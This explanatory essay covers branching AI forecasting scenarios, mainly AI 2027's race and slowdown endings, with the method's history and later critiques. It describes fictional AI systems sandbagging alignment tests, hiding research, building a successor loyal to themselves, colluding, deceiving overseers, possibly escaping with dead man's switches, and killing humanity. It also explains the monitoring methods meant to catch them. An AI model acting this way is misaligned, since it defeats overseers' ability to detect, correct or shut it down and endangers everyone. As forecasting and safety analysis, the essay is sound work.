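# Alternative endings in AI catastrophe scenarios, and how far risk forecasts depend on what developers and governments choose

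## What is a branching AI scenario, and what is it for?

A branching AI scenario is a detailed, dated account of how advanced artificial intelligence might develop, which splits at some event or decision, the *branch point*, into alternative continuations. Each continuation, up to its final outcome, is an *ending*. The best-known example, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), is about OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses its AI systems to speed up its own research until a committee has to decide whether to keep using a system it has come to distrust. In the *race ending*, the committee votes to keep going, and AI systems kill humanity in 2030. In the *slowdown ending*, it votes to slow down and reassess, and a small group of humans stays in control.

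A few terms recur in almost all writing of this kind. A *superintelligence* is an AI system much better than the best human at every cognitive task. The bar for *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is lower. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) uses the term for systems that match or beat humans on a wide variety of cognitive tasks. An AI system is *misaligned* when its goals differ from those its developers tried to give it. The main fear about a misaligned superintelligence is *AI takeover*, in which AI systems gain lasting control of the world against human wishes. *Concentration of power*, in which a few people gain lasting control through AI systems that obey them, could happen even if developers solved misalignment completely. Koessler and Schuett set a loose threshold for *catastrophe* of several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global social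 and political order.

The plot of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* depends on two quantities. A developer's *lead* is how far ahead of its nearest rival it is, measured in time. OpenBrain, the leading developer in the story, is three to nine months ahead of its competitors. The *AI R&D progress multiplier* is how many times faster algorithmic research goes with AI help than without. In the story, OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, so a week of research with AI achieves as much as a week and a half without it. The multiplier leaves out growth in computing power, which accounts for about half of current progress, according to the web edition.

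### One event described three ways

Take an invented case. A developer finds evidence that its best AI system is misaligned, and withdraws the system from use.

A *probability forecast* of this event would be "there is a 20% chance that a leading developer does this before the end of 2028". It has a date and a number, so anyone can check it later and score it alongside the forecaster's other forecasts. It leaves out how the event comes about, which a *scenario* would describe. For example, in March 2028 two engineers notice the system falsifying test results, the chief executive asks for a second opinion, the largest customer threatens to leave, and on the ninth day the board shuts the system down while a competitor catches up. A scenario may also include a probability. A *recommendation* would be that any developer in this position ought to withdraw the system within a day. Someone can firmly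 believe in the recommendation while giving the event a 1% chance, and can write the scenario to find out why the chance is so low.

People seldom use the term this consistently. In *Defining scenario*, Spaniol (2018) reports that scholars admit to being confused about what a scenario is, and traces the complaint to an often-repeated remark from 1991. The confusion arose partly because the people who popularized the method disagreed about whether a scenario should have anything to do with likelihood.

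### Kahn, Shell and the quarrel over probabilities

The method began with Herman Kahn, a defence analyst at the RAND Corporation who wrote short stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons. The magazine *strategy+business* dates the first of these stories to the late 1940s, while Millett (2009), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?*, puts the method's start in the 1950s. Millett writes that Kahn laid out different paths to a nuclear war with the Soviet Union, which convinced the US Air Force that different sequences of events could lead to many outcomes, some desirable and some not.

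In the Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios*, Kahn describes a scenario as a hypothetical sequence of events that could plausibly lead to a given situation. Writing one at length, he says, gives the analyst a feel for "the branching points dependent upon critical choices". He also argues that detail forces analysts to face dynamics they could avoid in an abstract discussion, and that invented case histories can partly make up for a shortage of real ones. That shortage is even more acute for superintelligence than it was for nuclear war. Kahn concedes that a scenario may do little for the possibilities it leaves out. He answers critics who found such stories misleading and therefore dangerous by saying that a scenario is not a predictive device.

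The method passed from Kahn to the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, whose planners drew on the expertise of his Hudson Institute, as Polytechnique Insights' *How Shell anticipated the 1973 oil crisis* recounts. Shell's scenarios of 1971 and 1972 described a world in which producing countries took power over the oil market from consumers and then cut production. An embargo and a global energy crisis followed in 1973 and established the method's reputation. Wilkinson and Kupers (2013), in *Living in the Futures*, nonetheless maintain that Shell wrote scenarios to break managers of the habit of assuming that the future would look much like the present, never to predict it.

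Shell's planners therefore asked only that a story be plausible, and avoided giving probabilities or recommendations. They also avoided sorting futures into good and bad because, as Wilkinson and Kupers put it, "there is nothing to learn in heaven, and no one wants to visit hell". Managers given three stories tended to pick the middle one as a best guess, so from 1989 Shell usually wrote two.

Unlike Shell, Ian Wilson's team at General Electric wrote four futures for the American consumer market and gave each an intuitive probability. Millett describes three objections to this practice. The numbers look more precise than anyone's knowledge justifies. They also make one scenario look like the forecast, when the least likely may be the most threatening. And teams that can agree on what is plausible rarely agree on how probable it is. But his own experience of more than 100 scenario projects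 favored using probabilities. Executives never treat all scenarios alike. They come to prefer the ones that suit their hopes, and having to state a probability reveals the assumption behind that preference, so colleagues can challenge it. This argument is especially strong for stories about human extinction, because readers will attach some probability to the ending even if the story doesn't give one.

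Some AI scenarios follow Shell's practice closely. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, finished a set called *Advanced AI: Possible Futures* in April 2025, the same month *AI 2027* came out. Its team chose nine yes-or-no questions, including whether AI can speed up the whole AI research process at least threefold and whether the United States is less than a year ahead of China. The answers allow 512 combinations. The team discarded those that were inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and sorted the rest into about ten types. The Centre does not present the resulting scenarios as predictions.

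### From a single line to a fork

*AI 2027* has a different origin, a blog post called *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021). Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, posted it on 6 August 2021. It is a history of the next five years of AI, written in as much realistic detail as he could manage. He wrote a history of 2022, took it as given, wrote 2023 on top of it, and repeated the process for later years. He objected that most authors pick an ending and arrange the story to reach it, whereas real events unfold forward in time. He says in the post that he often judged a passage implausible but moved on because he could think of nothing more plausible.

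The 2021 story has no branches. Chatbots attract a large public, AI systems learn to play the negotiation game Diplomacy, and by 2026 AI assistants do useful economic work. The story ends there because Kokotajlo, who had meant to continue to AGI, "chickened out", as he admitted in an introduction to *AI 2027* that a forum user named Manuel reposted. People later cited the story's reputation for accuracy as a reason to take its successor seriously, as the blogger Scott Alexander did at the start of *Introducing AI 2027*.

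By then Kokotajlo had worked on governance at OpenAI, left, and founded the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit. He wrote the content of *AI 2027* with Eli Lifland, a highly ranked competitive forecaster, Thomas Larsen, a former AI safety researcher, and Romeo Dean, who specialises in forecasting AI chip production. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, Alexander then rewrote the text in a livelier style.

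The team kept the forward method, writing the period up to mid-2025, asking what would happen next, writing the following period, and continuing to an ending. They scrapped the draft and started over many times. More than 100 people gave feedback, including dozens of specialists in AI governance and in technical work. The team also drew on about 25 *tabletop exercises*, games in which people play governments, companies and AI systems through an unfolding scenario. (The "About Us" page gives the number as "more than a dozen".) In the group's version, 8 to 14 players spend four hours on a game that starts in the story's April 2027, when an American company has built an AI system that outperforms human programmers and China has stolen a copy. Endings have included obedient AI, misaligned AI and, in a few cases, a world war.

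The group starts the game in April 2027 because that is the last period of the story that feels to them anywhere close to a robust prediction. The committee votes after that, so both endings fall entirely in the part of the story that they consider least robust as a prediction.

They finished the race ending first, and say they were not aiming for any particular outcome. They then wrote the slowdown ending because they also wanted to depict a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. In a note to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that this second ending, which went through several drafts, was harder to write because they were steering toward a good outcome from a difficult situation. The group also offered $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario, and David Abecassis, one of the early readers, wrote a further branch.

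### Accuracy as the goal, and what "2027" meant

Unlike Kahn and Shell, the AI Futures Project presents its story as a prediction. It says that *AI 2027* aims for predictive accuracy and is not a recommendation, and adds in a note that the authors hope events will turn out differently. The critic SE Gyges replies in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that readers broadly take it as a recommendation, whatever the authors intended. This criticism has some merit, because a story in which one vote leads to extinction and the opposite vote to survival clearly implies which choice is right, even if nobody states it.

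Before publishing its scenario, the AI Futures Project conceded that any forecast so specific "will inevitably be inaccurate". A story with hundreds of details will get some of them wrong, so its writers can only hope to be more accurate than others who forecast in as much detail. Kokotajlo had proposed this comparison in 2021, when he challenged future critics to find an equally detailed story from that year that had done better.

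The 2027 in the title was the authors' *mode* for the arrival of AGI at publication, the single most likely year. Their *medians*, the dates by which they thought AGI as likely as not to have arrived, were later. Alexander reported that Kokotajlo's median had slipped to 2028 while the team was still writing and that his co-authors' medians were later still. He suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", faster than roughly four out of five of the futures they had in mind. The medians are later than the mode because AGI can arrive only a little sooner than the most likely year but could arrive decades after it. A forecaster can therefore consistently hold that 2027 is the most likely year for AGI and that AGI will probably come later. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, illustrated the gap in *Thoughts on AI 2027* with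 curves from public forecasting platforms, which peaked around the end of 2027 and had their median in 2031.

### What a branch adds to a probability

Suppose two forecasters both put the probability of AI takeover at 40%. They seem to agree. Now let $T$ stand for takeover, and suppose that a developer with a suspect AI system will either carry on ($C$) or withdraw the system ($W$). The overall probability is a weighted sum:

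$$P(T) = P(T \mid C)\,P(C) + P(T \mid W)\,P(W)$$

Here $P(T \mid C)$ is a *conditional probability*, the probability of takeover given that the developer carries on, and $P(T \mid W)$ is the probability given that it withdraws the system. Suppose both forecasters think the two choices are equally likely. The first puts takeover at 70% if the developer carries on and 10% if it withdraws the system, so her overall probability is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.4. The second puts it at 40% either way, because he expects a competitor to build the same thing within months. She thinks withdrawing the system would lower the risk by 60 percentage points, while he thinks it would make no difference. They would therefore give a government very different advice, even though both put the overall probability of takeover at 40%.

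A branching scenario tells one story up to a decision, then follows it to different endings. *AI 2027* splits its story at a committee vote, which implies that the outcome can depend on that decision rather than on, say, an election or a shortage of chips. It also sets out the steps from the vote to each ending, so critics can dispute a particular step. The shared beginning helps isolate the effect of the choice. Real developers who withdraw a suspect system probably differ in many other ways from those who don't, so the probability of catastrophe given a withdrawal can reflect those differences as well as the withdrawal itself. In the story, both endings follow from the same company facing the same evidence with the same lead at the time of the vote.

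A branch is only an assertion, and authors can put it wherever they like. The two endings of *AI 2027* share a beginning, but that does not make them equally likely. They were also written in different ways. The race ending came from repeatedly asking what would happen next. The slowdown ending is closer to what the Hudson Institute's *Choosing a Perspective on the Future* describes as the normative approach, in which the analyst first chooses a future to reach or avoid and then looks for a sequence of events that might lead there, using relatively implausible steps if necessary. The slowdown ending is therefore better evidence that the authors could imagine a survivable path than that they expected the world to take it.

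## What happens in the two endings of AI 2027?

*AI 2027* follows a single storyline from mid-2025 to October 2027, when the committee votes on Agent-4, OpenBrain's most capable AI system.

### The shared opening

OpenBrain's main foreign rival is DeepCent, a fictional company that stands in for China's leading developers. In mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind, and the Chinese government starts bringing the country's best researchers into a collective led by DeepCent. But China has only about 12% of the world's AI-relevant computing power, so its intelligence agencies also plan to steal one of OpenBrain's models.

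In January 2027 a new model, Agent-2, triples the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic research. The safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped, and the company keeps it in-house. In February Chinese spies steal the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy. The President authorizes cyberattacks on DeepCent in return, but they do little damage.

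Agent-3 follows in March and is a better programmer than any human. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders sped up 30 times. But the AI R&D progress multiplier only reaches 4, because coding is one part of research and the other parts become the bottleneck. Agent-3 is also harder to supervise than earlier models, which worked through long problems in written English, a *chain of thought* that staff could read. Agent-3 reasons in "neuralese", long lists of numbers that it feeds back into itself. These can hold more than 1,000 times as much information as text, but people can't read them. The AI Futures Project concedes that the first systems to automate AI research may still think in mostly faithful English. In that case people would notice misalignment much more easily, and the story would be more optimistic.

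OpenBrain's multiplier rises to 10 in June and 25 in August. DeepCent, running the stolen Agent-2, has a multiplier of 10 and is two months behind. It has half OpenBrain's computing power, so the gap is more likely to grow than to shrink. China sounds out American diplomats about an arms control treaty, but no agreement follows.

OpenBrain finishes Agent-4 in September. Each copy is better at AI research than any human, and 300,000 copies running at about 50 times human speed make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

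Agent-4 is misaligned because of what its training rewarded. OpenBrain has a document, the Spec, that sets out the goals and rules its models should follow, but most of the training rewards success at difficult tasks. A small part aims at honesty, but outside a narrow range of checkable claims it can't distinguish honest answers from ones that merely look honest. Agent-4's resulting goals are to keep doing research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid being shut down, with almost no concern for what humans want. Agent-3 was also misaligned but never worked against the company. Agent-4 does, and it plans to make its successor, Agent-5, loyal to Agent-4 instead of the Spec. It has no reason to escape, because OpenBrain will let a system it trusts design Agent-5 anyway.

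The evidence against Agent-4 is circumstantial. Agent-3, which helps to monitor it, finds that copies of Agent-4 do better on some alignment tasks when random noise is added, as if the model had been holding back. Probes of its internal activity also repeatedly detect thoughts about deception and AI takeover, sometimes during unrelated work. But the probes are prone to false alarms, and any one of these oddities could be harmless. Kokotajlo and Lifland think it very plausible that nobody would catch such a system. There would then be no memo or vote, so both endings already depend on some luck.

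### The argument before the committee

In October a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, and foreign governments, including China's, demand a pause. The White House is already uneasy about the speed of progress and how much power one private company has. It sets up an Oversight Committee of government officials and OpenBrain's leadership. The worried researchers ask it to stop all internal use of Agent-4.

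The safety team argues that years of progress are now happening in weeks, that the whole project depends on Agent-4, and that there is a serious chance of AI takeover if the company keeps trusting it. They can't prove that Agent-4 is misaligned, but in experiments on models they had deliberately misaligned, OpenBrain's methods could not reliably detect or remove the misalignment. They would rather go back to Agent-3 and have it design a system that humans can understand, even if the new system is less capable.

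Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive. Some at the company also think that a misaligned Agent-4 could do little harm inside secure datacenters with Agent-3 watching it, although Agent-4 runs much of the company's cybersecurity. Their main argument is that DeepCent, the Chinese project, is still two months behind, so a slowdown would give up the American lead unless the government sabotaged DeepCent, probably with physical strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty. Both options seem extreme and unlikely. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and suggests a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and better monitoring while research continues at almost full speed.

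The two sides disagree mostly about whether it would be worse to waste the lead by stopping a trustworthy Agent-4 or to let an untrustworthy one design its own successor. The compromise helps only if more training can fix a fault that OpenBrain cannot reliably detect.

In the slowdown ending, public pressure and the members' own fears lead the committee to vote 6–4 to slow down and reassess. In the race ending, the same committee votes 6–4 to continue under the same pressure, so two members changing their votes would reverse either result.

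### The race ending

OpenBrain amends the Spec and does a little retraining, which removes the warning signs but not the misalignment. Agent-4 keeps working, but more cautiously, and its main task is now the research needed to build Agent-5.

Agent-4 is trying to build a successor that shares its goals without fully understanding what those goals are, which is the same problem its makers had. It has far more labor available than they do. Kokotajlo and Lifland put the number of human alignment researchers inside the project at about ten, compared with 300,000 copies of Agent-4 working at 60 times human speed. Agent-4 leaves most of the philosophical questions for later and gives Agent-5 a single goal, to make the world safe for Agent-4. It does much of this work openly, because research into making a model loyal to Agent-4 looks very similar to research into making one loyal to the Spec. Weaker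 models flag some of its explanations as suspicious, and the alignment team writes more urgent memos, which the company ignores.

In November 2027 OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 internally. Older models supervise it, but Agent-2 and Agent-3 are far less capable than it is, and Agent-4 is colluding with it. Agent-5 makes sure the committee sees reasons to trust it and no reasons to worry.

DeepCent has meanwhile fallen three months behind. China's leader fears that the United States could soon overthrow his government, and his safety researchers have frightened him about misalignment. He offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause AI development. Most of the American public wants to negotiate. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he agrees.

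Superintelligence arrives in December 2027. By then powerful members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders can consult Agent-5 directly, and almost everyone with access spends hours a day with it. Agent-5 gives useful advice and is very good at ordinary lobbying and office politics. The AI Futures Project avoids assuming that a superintelligence can persuade anyone of anything, and thinks the plot would still work if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist. A coup might already succeed, but humans could probably still shut Agent-5 down, so it waits while they hand over more authority, and December is the last month in which people have any plausible chance of controlling their future.

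In 2028 OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public, and it begins to transform the economy. It also persuades American commanders that China is using AI to build terrifying new weapons, and they drop their objections to taking humans out of the loop. China's AI systems make the same case in Beijing. Both countries set up special economic zones where AI directs the building of factories, and by the end of the year the factories produce a million robots a month. Only DeepCent-2, the latest Chinese model, understands what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same in Agent-5's place. The two have different goals, but they agree to support each other against the humans.

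In 2029 the arms buildup ends in an apparent diplomatic triumph, when the United States and China agree to replace their AI systems with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. It is supposedly built to want both countries to flourish, but it actually serves a compromise between the two misaligned systems. For a while people live very well, with cures for most diseases, an end to poverty and a generous basic income. Consensus-1 is in no hurry, since waiting makes success more certain and has almost no downside.

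By early 2030 the robot economy has filled its zones and large parts of the ocean. It expands around human settlements for about three months, until Consensus-1 finds people too much of an obstacle. In mid-2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, and drones hunt down the survivors. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies for study or possible revival. By 2035 datacenters and laboratories cover the Earth, and machines are spreading through the solar system.

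Humanity dies in this ending because it is in the way. This outcome depends on Agent-4 hardly caring about people, which Kokotajlo and Lifland say they are unsure of. They find it quite plausible that such a system would give human well-being some weight, in which case humans would still have lost control but might have survived.

### The slowdown ending

The vote to slow down doesn't switch Agent-4 off at once. OpenBrain first locks the shared memory through which its copies had been coordinating, so that they have to send each other messages in English. It also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which multiplies its expertise in the field by five. They question isolated copies of Agent-4 about its earlier research, and the copies, unable to agree on a story, contradict one another. It turns out that Agent-4 had mostly worked out how to read the inner workings of neural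 networks. It had kept this from the humans so that it could use the knowledge to make the next model loyal to itself. OpenBrain now has enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down, and restarts older models. (A later scenario, *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026), departs from the story over this shutdown.)

The researchers then build Safer-1, which has no neuralese and must think in English. They avoid training it to make its thoughts look nice, since that could teach it to hide its real thoughts. Safer-1 is much less capable than Agent-4, speeding up AI research by a factor of 20 rather than 70. It is still misaligned because its training was largely the same, but humans can follow its reasoning and would quickly notice any serious plotting.

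OpenBrain loses its lead as a result. In November 2027 the President compensates by using the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry. He effectively shuts down the AGI projects of the five next-largest American developers and has most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world total from 20% to 50%. The rival chief executives cooperate in return for seats in the merged organization.

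The merger leaves a small group in charge of AI systems that may soon be more powerful than any army. Several members fantasize about taking over the world. One way would be to give the systems a secret loyalty to a few people, which the systems would then build into their successors. Nobody tries this, because some have scruples, others worry that their allies or the AI systems would betray them, and the systems' readable reasoning makes a secret loyalty hard to hide. The Oversight Committee, now five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President, adopts rules against it. The whole committee must approve any change to the Spec, and every member can read the others' conversations with the AI systems.

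By December the American and Chinese systems are about equally capable, but OpenBrain has five times DeepCent's computing power, so China expects to fall permanently behind. It wants both countries to slow down and is considering war if they don't. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint research project and an international inspectorate. Switching off all the chips would be easiest to verify but extremely costly. Monitoring devices built into the chips would let work continue, if each country helped design them and inspectors could check for tampering. The engineers think this could work, but neither government wants to look as if it is giving in. The two governments sign nothing, and the United States tightens its export controls.

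In January 2028 OpenBrain produces Safer-2, which is aligned and about as capable as Agent-4 was in October. Hundreds of researchers had tried different training methods and read the models' reasoning to see which goals took hold. They went through many misaligned models before one method worked. Humans can no longer read the reasoning of the next model, Safer-3, but Safer-2 can. OpenBrain plans to have each trusted model supervise the design of a smarter one. AI 2027 calls the technical assumptions behind this ending optimistic.

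DeepCent suspects that its own model is also misaligned, but it can't slow down without falling further behind. China's leaders convince themselves that a quick fix will be enough, but it fails.

By February, Safer-3 has an AI R&D progress multiplier of 200, against 150 for DeepCent-1. When asked for strategic advice, it gives three options: hold back and let China get ahead, race for a decisive advantage, or make a deal. The President chooses to race, even though Safer-3 predicts that more time would lower the remaining risk of losing control of its successors.

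Safer-4, a superintelligence, arrives in April. AI systems wrote most of the tests it passed and most of its *safety case*, the structured argument that it is safe. The alignment team knows that if Safer-4 is misaligned, they won't find out until it's too late. Some of them beg for more time, but OpenBrain continues because DeepCent is close behind. Safer-4 happens to be aligned.

At a summit in June, American diplomats tell Chinese diplomats that DeepCent-2 is probably misaligned. The Chinese suspect a trick and refuse to hand over the model for inspection. They run American-designed tests on it themselves, and it passes. In July DeepCent-2 secretly approaches Safer-4, admits that it cares nothing for China, and offers to betray the country. The two systems divide up the resources of space, with most going to Safer-4, and draft a peace treaty as cover. Safer-4 reports the whole conversation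 accurately to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the treaty. Both governments sign and begin replacing their chips with ones that will run only Consensus-1, a new system that will enforce the treaty.

The treaty is popular and helps the Vice President win the November election. The committee has kept the contest mostly fair by giving both parties the same access to Safer-4. Over the next few years, disease and poverty decline. Around 2030, protests break out in China, DeepCent-2 sabotages the government's attempts to suppress them, and a bloodless coup leads to elections. Most countries then join a world government that is called the United Nations but is obviously under American control.

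This ending doesn't settle who rules in the long run. The Oversight Committee controls the AI systems and could give up that power. Members who favor democracy might alert Congress, which could demand control and later share it with the public. Or the committee could keep its power forever, perhaps after purging some members. *AI 2027* calls both outcomes plausible and says the members would probably have settled the matter among themselves back in 2028. The AI Futures Project's July 2026 scenario, *AI 2040*, summarizes the prediction of *AI 2027* as either extinction or irreversible concentration of power, which leaves out the possibility that the committee gives up its power.

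### The endings side by side

| Date | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | 6–4 vote to keep using Agent-4; quick fixes hide the problem | 6–4 vote to slow down; OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and builds Safer-1 |
| November 2027 | OpenBrain deploys Agent-5 internally; the President refuses China's offer of a pause | The President merges rival firms' computing power into OpenBrain |
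| December 2027 | Superintelligence arrives; last plausible chance of human control | American and Chinese systems are level; talks end without a treaty |
| January to June 2028 | Agent-5 spreads through government, the military and the economy | Safer-2 and Safer-3, then superintelligence (Safer-4) in April |
| July to December 2028 | Robot production reaches a million a month | Secret bargain between Safer-4 and DeepCent-2; chip replacement begins |
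| 2029 | Consensus-1 replaces both countries' AI systems | Rapid growth and widespread prosperity |
| 2030 | Consensus-1 kills humanity | Coup and elections in China; world government under American control |

The story's dates are best read as an order of events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the story's figures for 2025 with what happened and found that progress was running at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026 they revised that estimate to closer to 75%. At 65%, the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence, which takes up most of 2027 in the story, would last from late 2027 to mid-2029.

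In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, superintelligence arrives only four months later than in the race ending, and OpenBrain is still racing at that point. OpenBrain uses the extra months to replace a system that nobody can read with one that humans can, and to build successors from the new system. The American government passes up a deal with China in both endings, in November 2027 in one and December 2027 in the other.

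Both endings also contain a secret bargain between an American AI system and DeepCent-2, with a public treaty as cover and Consensus-1 to enforce it. The enforcement doesn't depend on trust. If one country broke the agreement when 30% of each country's chips already ran Consensus-1, it would have to fight that 30% of its own infrastructure as well as everything its rival has. The endings differ in whose interests the bargain serves. In the race ending, both parties are misaligned and no human knows the real terms. In the slowdown ending, the American system is loyal to its controllers, who know everything, while the Chinese government and the public in both countries believe the cover story. DeepCent-2 is still misaligned in that ending, and it gets a share of space.

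The two endings would look much the same to an ordinary person in 2029. In both, people have a basic income and new cures, the great powers are at peace, and the AI systems appear to be on humanity's side.

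## How much of the difference between the endings is due to the vote?

The two endings of *AI 2027* split at a 6–4 vote, but the vote alone doesn't determine whether humanity survives. Humanity dies after the vote to continue, although the President could still have accepted a pause that China offers a month later. The vote to slow down only gives people a chance, and they survive because many other things also go right.

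### What else has to go right

| Condition | If it failed | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Warning signs appear and someone leaks them in time | No vote takes place, and the race ending follows | The technology, then one employee's choice |
| Agent-4's lies come apart under questioning | OpenBrain has suspicions but no proof, and may go back to using Agent-4 | Mostly the technology |
| Readable reasoning costs little enough speed | DeepCent pulls ahead with a misaligned system | The technology |
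| Alignment succeeds within about three months | OpenBrain builds a misaligned superintelligence without knowing it | Mostly the technology |
| Merged computing power preserves the lead | DeepCent pulls ahead with a misaligned system | The President and rival chief executives |
| China does not attack | War, with an uncertain outcome | China's leaders |
| The committee does not seize power | Humans survive under the permanent rule of a few | The committee's members |

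The AI Futures Project doesn't describe what any of these failures would lead to, so readers have to infer it from other events in the story.

The warning signs and the leak come before the vote and occur in both endings, so they can't explain why the endings differ, but without them there would be nothing to vote on. The warning signs depend on a mistake by Agent-4. It foresaw that staff might add noise to its copies and watch for better results on alignment tasks, so it also underperformed on some unrelated tasks that it expected them to use for comparison. Kokotajlo and Lifland write in a note that it picked the wrong tasks. They are also unsure how hard a leading company would look for such a system, and whether the system would need to sabotage much research. The leak depends on a single person, and five months earlier OpenBrain had sidelined or fired employees who sympathized with AI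 safety, for fear that they would become whistleblowers.

After the vote, OpenBrain still has to find out whether its suspicions are correct. Agent-4's copies have told many lies, and because they have no shared memory, they have to keep inventing new ones to maintain the old. The alignment team collects these lies from the copies' messages and uses them to train a lie detector. Companies had ignored earlier detectors because they raised so many false alarms. The researchers then question saved versions of Agent-4 from one week earlier, two weeks earlier and so on. Even in isolation, these versions all claim that their research is too complicated for humans to understand. This defense fails because the questioners are experts who keep asking for details, and because humans turn out to be able to understand the discoveries. If it had worked, the committee would have had only the same circumstantial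 evidence as before, and a strong faction that wanted to keep going. The committee could still have stopped using Agent-4 on suspicion alone, so a failed interrogation might not have reversed the outcome.

Building a replacement depends on technical facts that a committee's vote can't change. OpenBrain bases Safer-1 on an early training stage of Agent-2 and removes the neuralese. It adds tools that reword the model's written thoughts, which makes it hard to hide messages in the phrasing. For large tasks, it has separate copies make a plan, explain it and carry it out. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, the company also enlists Agent-4 to help train Safer-1, because unaided humans can't keep up with the research. OpenBrain believes it can control Agent-4 while Agent-4 works on its own replacement. If that were wrong, Agent-4 could do to Safer-1 what it does to Agent-5 in the race ending.

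Safer-1 is still misaligned, and OpenBrain produces an aligned successor about three months after the vote. AI systems do most of the intellectual work and all of the coding, because hundreds of top human researchers would need many years to do it alone. The humans therefore rely on a system they know is misaligned. After that, each trusted model has to supervise the design of a smarter one. A similar arrangement had already failed when Agent-3 monitored Agent-4, but Agent-3 was misaligned and Safer-2 is not. If alignment had failed, the outcome would almost certainly have reversed. OpenBrain goes ahead with Safer-4 while some of its researchers are begging for more time, so it would probably have done the same if Safer-4 had been misaligned.

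Whether OpenBrain can delay without losing its lead depends on politics. The merger works because the heads of five rival companies don't sue and accept nominal payments for their computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland say that forcing them would be "a huge political and legal nightmare". American cyberattacks also help, slowing China's progress by 40% by February 2028. Without these advantages, DeepCent would probably have reached superintelligence first, with a model that its makers had failed to align.

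The slowdown also depends on China's leaders deciding against war. They were already preparing to invade Taiwan, where a single manufacturer makes more than 80% of America's AI chips. The President chooses to race for a decisive advantage even though Safer-3 warns that China might respond with war, possibly nuclear war. He hopes that China won't fight, or that the two countries could make a deal before a war went nuclear. A war might kill a great many people, but it might also cut off the chips that the American AI project needs and leave humans in charge of a badly damaged world, so it would not lead straight to the race ending.

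### When the vote is decisive

The technical conditions imply that the vote decides survival only if alignment is neither too hard nor too easy. If it is so hard that three months of AI labor can't solve it, humanity probably dies whichever way the committee votes. If a little retraining would have fixed Agent-4, humanity could survive either way. *AI 2027* assumes a difficulty in between, where the quick fix fails and the three-month effort succeeds, but the committee has no way of knowing that this is the case.

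The effect of the vote is the probability of survival after slowing down minus the probability of survival after carrying on. If the two stories are taken at face value, this is 100 percentage points, since humanity survives in one and dies in the other. Someone who multiplied rough odds for each condition might put survival at 25% after slowing down and 5% after carrying on, which would make the effect 20 points. That would still be an enormous effect for one decision, but disaster would remain the most likely result of voting to slow down.

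### What the authors claim for the hopeful ending

The AI Futures Project thinks slowing down is the better choice, but it doesn't endorse many of the other things people do in either ending. It describes the slowdown ending as its best guess at how people could muddle through with luck, some nasty shocks, changes of course, hard technical work on alignment, and "virtuous people winning power struggles".

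The group doesn't think anyone should aim for this. It says many seem to be aiming for something like it, most notably Anthropic and OpenAI, and would love to see them sketch their own version in about ten pages.

The group later recommended Plan A, an internationally verified slowdown. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing a podcast episode on the plan, report that Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopt it. An improvised slowdown in the middle of a race is presumably riskier.

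### The case that slowing down would fail

Max Harms, writing for MIRI but speaking only for himself, considers the race ending the only realistic one. He says the slowdown ending contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles". He doesn't object to exercises in hope, and has written one himself, but thinks authors should clearly label them as such.

Some of Harms's objections are about whether the committee would vote to slow down at all. In the story, 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem, and he points out that the vast majority don't. He expects the warnings to be so ambiguous that people in power learn to ignore them. He also doubts that Donald Trump or Xi Jinping would worry much about misalignment. He thinks leaders who are used to managing people would ask for better oversight, when the problem calls for a fundamentally different kind of mind. He holds this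 view tentatively, because people with an engineering background, such as Elon Musk or Sam Altman, might influence these leaders.

Other objections would apply even if the committee voted the right way. The most serious is that Agent-4 could escape. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 stays in its datacenters because it expects OpenBrain to keep trusting it. Harms replies that Agent-4 will have read *AI 2027* and will know that a committee might shut it down. He expects it to copy itself elsewhere as a precaution and to set up dead man's switches that would trigger if the company tried to shut it down. It could then campaign for legal personhood, and he thinks countries such as India, Russia or Saudi Arabia might gladly host it.

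Kokotajlo and Lifland considered this possibility but think escape is less likely, because someone would eventually notice and escaping would do Agent-4 more harm than good. They admit they could be wrong. Agent-4 might find it difficult to make its successor loyal. Getting caught might do it little harm if a company in a hurry applied a poor fix to the copies the company still had. And copies outside the datacenters could move faster, since they would no longer need human approval. If Harms is right about escape, the vote comes too late, because the committee can shut down only the copies it controls.

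Harms also has a technical objection to selecting hard for systems that seem safe, though he approves of removing neuralese and of not training the model's written thoughts to look nice. He says developers who select this way are using "The Most Forbidden Technique", which means training a model against the same signals they rely on to catch it misbehaving. A model can pass this selection by becoming safe or by learning to look safe. OpenBrain runs this risk with Safer-2, because it tries many training methods and judges them by what it reads in the model's reasoning. The story assumes that the reasoning stays honest.

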